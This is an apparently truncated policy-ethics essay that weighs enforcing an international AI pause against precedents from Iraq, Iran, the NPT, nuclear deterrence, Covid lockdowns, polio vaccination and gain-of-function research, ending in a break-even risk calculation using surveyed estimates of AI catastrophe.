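The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the clearest case of preventive force used on mistaken evidence. President George W. Bush's government said Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, argued against waiting for certainty: "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." Advocates of an enforced AI pause similarly argue that proof of a dangerous superintelligence would come too late.

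UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden it successfully. Their legislatures had voted for force, but the Security Council had not, and Iraqis had no vote on the war. An American-led search team reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of the banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles reported deaths, recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths in the ten years after the invasion.

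Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state would need "credible evidence" before using force, but many officials sincerely thought their evidence was credible before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A rule that lets the attacker judge its own evidence would not have prevented that invasion, though giving the inspectors a few more months might have. Inspection would help less with an AI model, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is.

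### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later by bombing three nuclear sites. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build a bomb within months and that it threatened Israel's survival. American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building one. But Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a level far higher than any power station needs. If enriched further, this was enough for around ten bombs. The day before Israel attacked, the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations.

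The twelve-day war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, including 436 civilians counted by HRANA, a US-based Iranian human rights group. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. The Iranian dead included nuclear scientists bombed in their homes, along with relatives and neighbours. Robert Johnson had expected that an attack on China's programme would have to kill scientists to have a lasting effect.

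President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had delayed the programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The attacks destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but they also led Iran to suspend its cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors could then no longer account for Iran's most important material, its enriched uranium.

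On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, wider war against Iran. Its declared aims included destroying Iran's missile forces and keeping it from a nuclear weapon. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. This war began eight months after the first, so the attackers clearly did not think the earlier strikes had removed the danger. A strike on a data centre could likewise be only the first of several.

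### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most states that could have built nuclear weapons have never been bombed to stop them. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today only nine do. American alliances and pressure explain part of this, and so does the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 parties.

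Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they may develop nuclear power and can expect help with it. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being, but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. MIRI's draft agreement uses several of the same ideas and departs from others.

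| | NPT | MIRI's draft treaty on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must abstain | Everyone except five states | Everyone, under the same limits |
| What members keep or receive | Peaceful nuclear technology | Existing models and safe applications |
| Response to a violation | The IAEA reports it to the UN Security Council | Any party may use force on its own judgement if it thinks the matter urgent |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, after giving up chip clusters |

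The NPT has failed in some important cases. Iraq was a party, and inspectors visited its declared sites throughout the 1980s while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA responded by asking states for wider access, including to undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But South Africa dismantled six finished weapons and joined in 1991, and inspectors were able to check its account.

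Critics of the treaty usually complain that it binds states unequally. Its disarmament clause has no deadline, and the five recognised nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. The last agreement limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. India, which never joined the treaty, has called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Israel, which also never joined and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, has bombed nuclear facilities in three member states.

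MIRI's draft is formally more equal, since it sets the same training limits for everyone, but it would preserve an existing inequality because American and Chinese companies would keep the best models and most of the expertise. Hansson's fair-system condition would count against both treaties unless the leading states shared more of the benefits. The unfairness also weakens a treaty in practice. A government that sees the treaty as a way of keeping it behind has a reason to cheat, and its citizens have less reason to regard a strike to enforce the treaty as legitimate.

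### Nuclear deterrence as an imposed risk

The nuclear powers also impose a standing risk on each other's civilians. Each tries to deter attacks by threatening to kill millions of people in return. Most of those people never agreed to this, and an accident or a false alarm could kill them even if no leader wanted a war.

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads because every driver has a baby tied to his front bumper. He argued that tying the babies there is wrong even if they all survive, because it uses them to control the drivers. Ramsey concluded that a state must not threaten cities. He thought it could threaten military targets, since the civilian deaths that such attacks would inevitably cause would still deter an enemy. Walzer replied that a government that relies on those deaths to deter an enemy can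 hardly call them unintended.

Walzer also thought the comparison with babies unfair in one respect, because people under nuclear threat go to work, raise families and mostly forget about it, whereas a baby tied to a bumper is a prisoner. On this view, deterrence is a pure risk for as long as it succeeds, much like Russian roulette played on a sleeping man. Anyone who thinks the sleeper is wronged should hesitate to excuse deterrence just because its victims rarely notice it.

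The American philosopher Gregory Kavka found a paradox in nuclear deterrence. Suppose that only a sincere threat of retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack. Carrying out the threat after an attack would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and prevent nothing. Most people also believe that it is wrong to intend to do something wrong, but a sincere threat requires that intention. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do. He argued that such a threat is justified only if the risk it imposes on innocent people is not out of proportion to the danger it prevents.

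A threat to bomb data centres is less paradoxical, because carrying it out could still do some good by stopping the project. The paradox returns if the threatened state has nuclear weapons, because the attacker then relies on its own nuclear arsenal to deter retaliation, which means making a threat that it would be wrong to carry out. The MAIM standoff would have this problem wherever both rivals are nuclear powers.

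The political philosopher Henry Shue pointed out that making nuclear threats more discriminating can make them less stable. Missiles accurate enough to spare cities are also accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles, which gives each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. Better cyberweapons against AI projects could have a similar drawback. They would kill fewer people than bombs, but governments might use them sooner and on weaker evidence.

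Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Supporters of deterrence see this as evidence that the risk was worth taking, while critics point to Arkhipov and say the world was lucky. The record cannot show who is right, because even if the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without one.

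### Where the analogy to AI holds and where it fails

The cases above help show how governments behave when they are afraid, but they are less reliable evidence of whether an AI agreement could work, because AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways.

Experts disagree about how visible AI development is. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that data centres and their power supplies are physical infrastructure, and that a treaty could require data centres to record how their chips were used. Amir, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, thinks that data, algorithms, computing power and talent are too widely spread for inspection to work as it does at a uranium plant. He notes that the Chinese company SMIC still produced advanced chips for Huawei phones after the United States restricted chip exports.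 Daley and Amir are looking at different stages of the problem. Inspectors could probably find the enormous clusters that train today's leading models. They would struggle to find a better algorithm or a stolen copy of a finished model, and a missile strike on the original data centre would not destroy either one.

Verification can also expose secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to check could also spy. The two sides settled on a treaty that did not ban underground tests. Daley expects AI to worsen the conflict between verification and secrecy, because each improvement in monitoring can reveal more about a rival's methods, and better analysis lets inspectors infer more from what they see. An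 AI treaty might likewise ban only what states can easily check, leaving them suspicious of each other's remaining work.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its commercial value. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses no customers, and the NPT could offer it civilian nuclear power in return. The same AI model may be both dangerous and commercially valuable, so companies and their users would press for exemptions, and a government could plausibly present a forbidden training run as ordinary business. Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap too, as Iran's enrichment plants show, but the extra enrichment needed for a bomb has little civilian use.

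The two dangers also differ in how much cheating the world can survive. The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. It has not always succeeded. When North Korea built a bomb, other states adapted. MIRI's drafters believe that humanity would not survive the first uncontrolled superintelligence. If they are right, AI inspectors would have to meet a higher standard than nuclear inspectors ever have, and the case for using force would be stronger than it was against Iraq or China.

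For now, a small violation would probably not be fatal. Sixteen H100 chips, the draft treaty's limit, would need about 20 years at full rated speed to perform 10²⁵ operations, fewer than many existing models needed for training. That leaves inspectors plenty of time to find a hidden laboratory. The margin would shrink as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine months.

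Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems carrying out more AI research by themselves, and slow specified kinds of development when those signs appear. The aim is to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that neither side gains from it. This is close to how nuclear inspection works at its best, and it endangers far fewer people than bombing. But the proposal depends on the signs appearing early enough for governments to act.

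Finally, Kennedy, Begin and their critics all knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous, though they disagreed about who would build them and whether anyone would use them. Experts on AI still disagree about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. A government that bombed a data centre could therefore be right about the chips, the training run and the builders' plans, but still have killed people to stop something harmless.

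## What does pandemic policy show?

Public health officials also endanger some people to protect others, but unlike leaders who attack weapons programmes, they can learn fairly quickly whether a measure is working, because they can count infections and deaths. Even so, they have disagreed bitterly over lockdowns, an oral polio vaccine that occasionally causes polio, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

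### Who poses the danger in a pandemic?

In September 2020 Manchester Metropolitan University effectively confined students to their accommodation. John and Curran (2021), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, point out that most of them had little to fear from the coronavirus, so the rule was justified as a way to protect older people they might infect, not the students themselves. John and Curran compare the rule with an imaginary law that forces every woman between 50 and 70 to have breast screening every two years. Such a law would be wrong even if it did more good than harm overall, because a woman who misses a mammogram endangers nobody else.

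One argument for infection control is based on self-defence. Bystanders may restrain a man who waves a knife at passers-by even if he has not yet hurt anyone. On this view, infection control similarly restrains people who may spread a disease ("vectors") to protect those it may harm ("victims"). In a pandemic almost everyone is both a vector and a victim.

The argument from self-defence is strongest when applied to someone who has tested positive. It is weaker for a healthy student, who is probably not infectious. John and Curran concede that one young person's trip to the pub adds very little risk. They compare the problem to flying, which does a great deal of damage to the climate even though each passenger adds almost none.

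Lockdowns also harmed people in ways unrelated to any danger those people posed to others. If a woman's cancer goes undiagnosed because hospitals have postponed appointments, the missed diagnosis is a side effect of protecting other people, not self-defence against her. Some rules harmed the people they were meant to protect. Marsden (2026), in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*, reports that Britain's official inquiry found that restrictions on visiting care homes did "immense" harm.

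### Deaths averted and schooling lost

Sweden advised people to keep their distance in spring 2020 but did not order a lockdown. *The unseen toll* (Ege, Mellace and Menon, 2023) estimates what a lockdown would have changed by comparing Sweden with a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted average of other countries whose death rates had closely followed Sweden's before the pandemic. Norway, Denmark, Lithuania and New Zealand had the most weight. From late March to the end of September, Sweden had on average about 3,400 more deaths than the synthetic Sweden, and the gap peaked at about 4,400. Nearly all the extra deaths were among people aged 65 or over.

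A second statistical method gave about 3,100 deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 500 to 5,700. Both methods assume that Sweden's outcomes would have kept tracking those of the other countries if it had locked down as they did. If more infected travellers had reached Stockholm than Oslo before March, the estimates would include some deaths that the missing lockdown did not cause. The study also ends before vaccines arrived. Several estimates put Sweden's excess mortality from 2020 to 2022 among the lowest in Europe.

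The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July 2020 if it had locked down a week earlier. That is 48 per cent of first-wave deaths, according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. The figure is a modelled estimate of the effect of locking down earlier, not of how many lives the lockdown saved. The inquiry rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, but found that if they had introduced milder restrictions sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

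Children lost schooling because of a disease that rarely made them seriously ill. Di Pietro (2023), in *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement*, combined many studies and found an average learning deficit of 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. *The Impact of School Closures on Learning and Mental Health of Children* describes two other reviews that found smaller deficits, of about 0.10 and 0.11, though in one of them only one of the eleven studies had a low risk of bias. Most of this research compares pupils' results with those from earlier years, so it cannot fully separate the effect of closed schools from that of illness and worry at home.

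School closures generally set poorer children back more. A Dutch study summarised in *Does COVID-19 persistently affect educational inequality after school reopening?* found that closing schools for eight weeks could set pupils back by as much as a fifth of a school year, with the largest losses among those from disadvantaged homes. Some of the damage was temporary. In *Effects of the COVID-19 school lockdowns on language and math performance*, Oostdam, van Diepen and colleagues (2023) followed 5,125 primary pupils in The Hague. The youngest fell behind after the first lockdown, but most pupils had caught up after the second.

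### Contractualism against cost-benefit analysis

These figures do not show how many lost school days would be too many to prevent one death. Economists answer this with cost-benefit analysis, which converts every kind of harm into money and adds them up. Bognar (2024), in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, explains how they price a death. If workers accept an extra $900 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing them, then 10,000 such workers receive $9 million for one expected death. On this basis, a pandemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $900 billion.

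John and Curran object that this method counts the wrong things. They imagine a coffee chain's representative who proves to the prime minister that the costs of a lockdown exceed its benefits once he includes everyone's irritation at missing their morning coffee. They think the prime minister should ignore her, because no amount of missed coffee matters when lives are at stake.

Their alternative is ex ante contractualism, which compares individuals' complaints about the risks they face. Because everyone may infect everyone else, they start from a strict lockdown for all and ask which groups can "contract out". For example, schoolchildren might propose reopening schools. The proposal should succeed if a typical child's complaint about losing her education is stronger than anyone else's complaint about the extra infections.

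John and Curran add up complaints across people when the complaints on each side are serious. Suppose that ending a lockdown would give a million older people a complaint of strength 0.4, while continuing it would give 500,000 possible cancer patients a complaint of strength 0.7. The complaints against ending the lockdown total 400,000 and those against continuing it total 350,000, so it should continue.

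Bognar argues that this contractualist approach fails when small harms recur. Suppose an older person would lose 5 units of well-being by dying, while a lockdown would cost a young person 0.1 units a year for 49 years through lower earnings or repeated depression. Each year's loss seems too small to set against a death, but together they come to 4.9 units. If contractualists ignore the yearly losses, they dismiss a burden nearly as bad as death, but if they count them, they let small harms outweigh a life, which is what they disliked about cost-benefit analysis.

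Contractualists can accept the second option with little change to their view. They object to adding up losses across different people, and here one person bears all 49 losses. They would have to give up the idea that some kinds of harm never matter when compared with a death, but they could still refuse to add together a million people's missed coffees.

Bognar's other objection is harder to answer. Public health ethics normally presumes in favour of liberty, so officials should begin with the mildest measure and justify each step beyond it. John and Curran instead begin with the harshest measure and require people to justify being released from it. Bognar says that this would keep nurseries permanently closed, because small children are always passing on infections. John and Curran could limit their argument to deadly diseases, but to decide which diseases are deadly enough they would have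 to weigh the benefits of restrictions against their burdens, much as Bognar does.

Cost-benefit analysis does not measure liberty well either, as Bognar admits, so he adds a separate presumption in favor of liberty. His presumption is that if a strict policy and a lax one do about the same total harm, the government should choose the lax one, even if it is slightly worse overall. A contractualist could adopt the same rule.

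### Did governments know enough?

In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020) accept that lockdowns can be justified in theory, but object that governments imposed and extended them on poor data and flawed models. A state needs good evidence of guilt before it imprisons a suspect, and they think it needs similarly good evidence before it confines a whole population. They also suspect epidemiologists of exaggerating, since forecasters get more blame for predicting too few deaths than for predicting too many.

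In reply, van Basshuysen and White checked the facts behind these charges in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021). The Imperial College London model, which influenced the British government most, assumed that the virus would kill 0.9 per cent of those it infected, which was consistent with later estimates. In the scenario closest to what Britain did, the model projected a peak of about 4,000 patients in intensive care, and the actual peak in England alone was about 3,900.

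The charge of exaggeration was also partly a misreading. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial had said that the data were consistent with anything from 63 to 136,000 cases of the human form of mad cow disease, and fewer than 200 people died. Brennan and his co-authors wrote that the group had predicted about 136,000 deaths. People could misuse forecasts of AI catastrophe in the same way by quoting only the top of a range.

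The studies of coronavirus lockdowns that van Basshuysen and White cite in their reply appeared after the lockdowns began, so leaders could not have relied on them in March 2020. Van Basshuysen and White suggest that less evidence may be enough to act in an emergency, because waiting for proof can mean acting too late. In *The Epistemic Duties of Philosophers* (van Basshuysen and White, 2021), they stress that they never claimed lockdowns were justified, only that the case against them rested on errors.

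The emergency argument excuses the first weeks of a restriction much better than the later months. A government that acts on weak evidence can start collecting better evidence the next day, and if it does not, Brennan and his co-authors have a fair complaint.

### The oral polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains live but weakened poliovirus. A vaccinated child sheds the virus for several weeks, and where sanitation is poor it spreads to other children and often immunises them too. The vaccine paralyses about one person for every 2.7 million doses. Of 125 people paralysed this way in the United States between 1980 and 1994, about a third were healthy people in close contact with someone recently vaccinated. Where few children are vaccinated, the weakened virus can also circulate for a year or more, regain its strength and cause outbreaks.

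The contacts never agreed to this risk, and many did not know about it. But when the global eradication campaign began in 1988, wild polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year. Almost any unvaccinated child was safer with the campaign than without it, so the campaign would have been permissible even on the ex ante view.

This justification weakened as wild polio disappeared. The last outbreak of wild polio to start in the United States was in 1979, and from then on the vaccine caused most American cases. In 2000 the country switched entirely to an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot cause polio. Poorer countries mostly kept the oral vaccine, because it is cheaper, needs no injections and is better at stopping the virus from spreading through the gut. Their children therefore still faced a risk that American children no longer did. The risk returned to the United States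 in 2022, when a vaccine-derived virus paralysed an unvaccinated man in New York State.

An attempt to remove the risk then made it worse. Wild type 2 poliovirus, one of three types, had last appeared in 1999, but the type 2 virus in the vaccine was causing about 90 per cent of vaccine-derived outbreak cases. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine without type 2. Planners wanted every child to get at least one dose of the killed vaccine as a replacement, but manufacturers could not make enough, and tens of millions of children missed it.

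Some type 2 vaccine virus was still circulating, and it spread among children born after the switch. Health workers fought these outbreaks with the old type 2 vaccine, which ended some of them and started others. In 2020 type 2 outbreaks paralysed more than 1,000 people. A draft evaluation for the eradication programme in 2024 called the switch "an unqualified failure" and counted more than 3,300 paralysed children.

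Since 2021 health workers have used a redesigned type 2 vaccine whose weakened virus is much less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. In 2024 wild polio paralysed 99 people, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan, while vaccine-derived viruses paralysed roughly 300 worldwide. Both figures fell in 2025.

### Making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from person to person. The researchers hoped to learn which mutations would give warning of a pandemic. A laboratory accident could have started a pandemic, and hardly anyone outside the field had a say in whether to take that risk.

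The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger in 2014. American high-containment laboratories had recorded about two staff infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory operation. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at between 5 and 60 per cent, so each laboratory would have a roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. A pandemic of this kind might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher chance of 1 in 1,000, each year of such work at one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average.

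Fouchier answered that the average record of American laboratories did not apply to his own, which had vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He multiplied the chances that each safeguard would fail and concluded that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this calculation did not allow enough for human error. In 2014, for example, American government scientists sent colleagues live anthrax that they believed was dead, and shipped a mild flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

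The two estimates differ by a factor of millions, although both sides could consult records of real accidents. An AI developer can make the same mistake as Fouchier by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards when one error, such as a flaw in the test environment, could defeat them all.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers to pause existing ones. The pause affected about twenty projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let around half continue. It ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a system for reviewing risky proposals one by one. The reviewers considered only a handful of projects. Critics complained that the government kept the reviewers' names secret and that NIH, which funded most of the research, decided which proposals to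 send them.

In 2026 the American rules rest on an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. It ended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for that policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal money for life-science research for up to five years. The government cannot stop privately funded experiments by withholding grants, and the order only called for a plan to deal with them.

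These funding pauses are the closest public health precedent for an AI pause. Both stop people from creating a new danger, whereas a lockdown restricts people who have done nothing to create one. The funding pauses didn't require military force, because the government was paying for most of the research and could stop. Private companies pay for most advanced AI development, so a government couldn't pause most of it by withdrawing funding.

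### Applying the public health tests to an AI pause

In 1984 legal experts drew up the Siracusa Principles on when a state may restrict people's rights. Public health lawyers often use these principles, which require a restriction to be necessary, proportionate, the least intrusive that would work, limited in time and open to review. The ethicist Ross Upshur and others add that society must support the people it restricts.

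Necessity is the hardest condition for an AI pause to meet. In spring 2020 governments could count infections and hospital patients and see within weeks whether the numbers were falling. Nobody can yet measure the risk from superintelligence in this way. Officials can count chips, large training runs and cases in which AI agents break out of a test, but they do not know how these numbers relate to the chance of catastrophe. Another year without a catastrophe would not show that a pause had worked either, because developers who think their systems are safe expect the same result without a pause.

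A government can reasonably impose mild measures on weak evidence if it works to improve that evidence. It could license large training runs on this basis, but not bomb a data centre. John and Curran's distinction between vectors and victims supports the same conclusion. A company training a leading model is like someone with symptoms, and a university laboratory with twenty chips is like the healthy student. People who live beside a data centre are not vectors, so self-defence against vectors gives no reason to endanger them.

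Like John and Curran's universal lockdown, MIRI's draft treaty starts with a broad ban and lists exemptions. Bognar's presumption of liberty favours starting with safety tests, audits and chip registration, and going further only if these fail. MIRI's drafters could reply that by then it may be too late. The British inquiry's findings give some support to both sides, since governments that waited in early 2020 later needed harsher rules than they might have needed if they had acted sooner. The best response to that danger is to adopt the mild measures soon, while the evidence is still incomplete, so that a government is less likely to have to choose between using force and doing nothing.

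To judge whether a measure is proportionate, officials have to count the harm it does as carefully as the harm it prevents. Polio programmes count the people their own vaccine paralyses, and rich countries gave up the oral vaccine when it was causing more polio than the wild virus. States that enforce a pause should likewise publish estimates of deaths from sanctions, strikes and delayed medicines. They should also say beforehand how much harm would make them stop, a limit that Article XII does not set.

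Emergency powers need an end date. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 required Parliament to review it every six months and expired after two years. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends time limits and regular reports for future emergency powers. MIRI, which has drafted an agreement to pause AI, could object that a pause with an end date might expire before anyone has learned to control superintelligence, and the danger would return. A vote every year or two on whether to renew the pause, based on published evidence, would partly answer this objection.

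Ending a restriction can be as dangerous as imposing one. None of the four UK governments had a plan for ending the first lockdown when they imposed it. China abandoned its much stricter Zero COVID policy in December 2022, and studies reviewed in *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung et al.) estimated that between 0.71 and 1.87 million excess deaths followed. An AI pause could also end badly if companies improved their algorithms and stockpiled chips during it. Governments would need to raise the limits in steps and check the results of each step before taking the next.

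The British inquiry published its findings on the government's decisions more than five years after the first lockdown, so they can help only in the next pandemic. Reviewing pathogen experiments before they begin is a better model for AI, provided the reviewers are independent. An AI company that judged the safety of its own model, or a state that judged its own evidence for an attack, would lack independence in the same way as NIH in its double role as funder and gatekeeper.

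Governments supported some people during lockdowns far better than others. Britain paid up to 80 per cent of the wages of workers who could not work, which cost about £70 billion. Children got much less. The official in charge of helping England's pupils catch up asked for about £15 billion and resigned in 2021 when the government offered £1.4 billion. Bognar considers whether a promise to compensate the young later could justify a strict lockdown, but that justification depends on governments keeping the promise. States planning an AI pause should therefore set money aside before it starts, particularly for people with little political influence, such as patients who need new treatments and workers in countries that had no part in the decision.

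## How can the risks be compared when the probabilities are disputed?

Scientists who estimated the danger from altered flu viruses had records of laboratory accidents to work from, yet their estimates differed by a factor of millions. No superintelligence has ever existed, and no state has ever bombed another's AI project to prevent one. A government considering an enforced pause therefore has to guess at both the danger from superintelligence and the danger from enforcement, but it can work out which guesses would change its decision.

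### The break-even condition

If only lives count, enforcement is worthwhile when it prevents more deaths from AI than it causes through war and delay. The fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe, multiplied by the deaths it would cause, must exceed the added probability of war, multiplied by the deaths in that war, plus the cost of delay:

Δp × A > Δq × W + C

Δp is the fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe, and A is the number of people it would kill. Δq is the rise in the probability of war, and W is the number who would die in it. C is the number who would die because useful AI arrived later.

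In this example, which uses illustrative figures, an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive and a war would kill 5 billion. Enforcing a pause raises the probability of the war by one percentage point, which adds 50 million expected deaths.

| | Effective enforcement | Weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI risk | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| Average deaths prevented | 328 million | 41 million |
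| Average deaths from war | 50 million | 50 million |
| Balance before counting delay | 278 million saved | 9 million lost |

The break-even point is about 0.6 points. Two advisers who agree about the war and the danger of superintelligence could still give opposite advice because they disagree about how well enforcement would work.

The condition is utilitarian in that it depends on the total number of lives, regardless of who bears the risk. A policy that meets the condition could still worsen the prospects of individuals who live beside a data centre.

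### Estimates of AI catastrophe

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. A public audience at Harvard gave a higher average, 50.5 per cent, on a similar question, probably because worried people were more likely to attend.

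Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe from under 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though the experts did not all mean the same thing by catastrophe.

Some recent warnings are stronger. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports a similar warning from a researcher at a leading AI company. More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems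 and catastrophic risk*).

AI systems' estimates of the risk vary less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the researchers' question and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because the models were trained on much the same text.

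Headline figures can also refer to disasters much smaller than extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years, where catastrophic meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For extinction, Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which the AI experts' median estimate of the risk from AI this century was roughly 3 per cent. The tournament's "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent.

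Enforcement cannot remove more risk than exists. The table treats each estimate as the chance that everyone dies and shows how much of that risk enforcement would have to remove to offset the illustrative war.

| Estimate | Risk | Share that enforcement must remove |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 4% |
| Language models, median | 10% | 6% |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament's AI experts, median | 3% | 20% |
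| Tournament's superforecasters, median | 0.38% | More than all of it |

Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' figure can reject enforcement on these terms, however well it would work. On the other estimates, even a modest effect would be enough to justify it. The required shares would be higher if many people survived an AI takeover. The researchers' question allowed for this possibility by including disempowerment.

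Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed, since it depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. Survey respondents may already have assumed some future regulation when they gave their figures. A comparison should therefore count only the risk that force removes beyond what milder measures would. If licensing and inspections would cut the risk by 3 points, and the same measures plus airstrikes would cut it by 3.4, the airstrikes contribute 0.4 points, which is below break-even.

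### Deaths in a nuclear war

The figure of 5 billion deaths comes from the high end of the research. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. In their largest scenario, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills about 360 million people directly, and more than 5 billion starve within two years. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion, mostly through famine in other countries.

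These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that fires lift enormous amounts of soot high into the atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional nuclear exchange and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Critics replied that the simulated area contained too little material to burn.

| War | Deaths | Fall in AI risk that offsets one extra point of war risk |
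|---|---|---|
| Major war without famine | 360 million | 0.04 points |
| Regional war with famine | 2 billion | 0.24 points |
| Major war with famine | 5 billion | 0.61 points |

The probability of war is even harder to estimate. Kennedy's odds for the Cuban crisis were a guess, and no state has bombed the leading AI project of a nuclear power. If such an attack raised the risk of the worst war by ten percentage points, it would have to cut AI risk by about six points to offset this, which is more than the median AI researcher's estimate of the entire risk.

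### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. That is about 62 million deaths a year. If superintelligence could prevent all of them, a delay of four and a half years would lose as many lives as effective enforcement saves in the illustrative example, which is 278 million. If it could prevent a tenth, the delay would have to last 45 years to lose that many.

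Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x is below about 97 per cent. If survivors would gain only 20 extra years, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

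This simple model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Another of Bostrom's models lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

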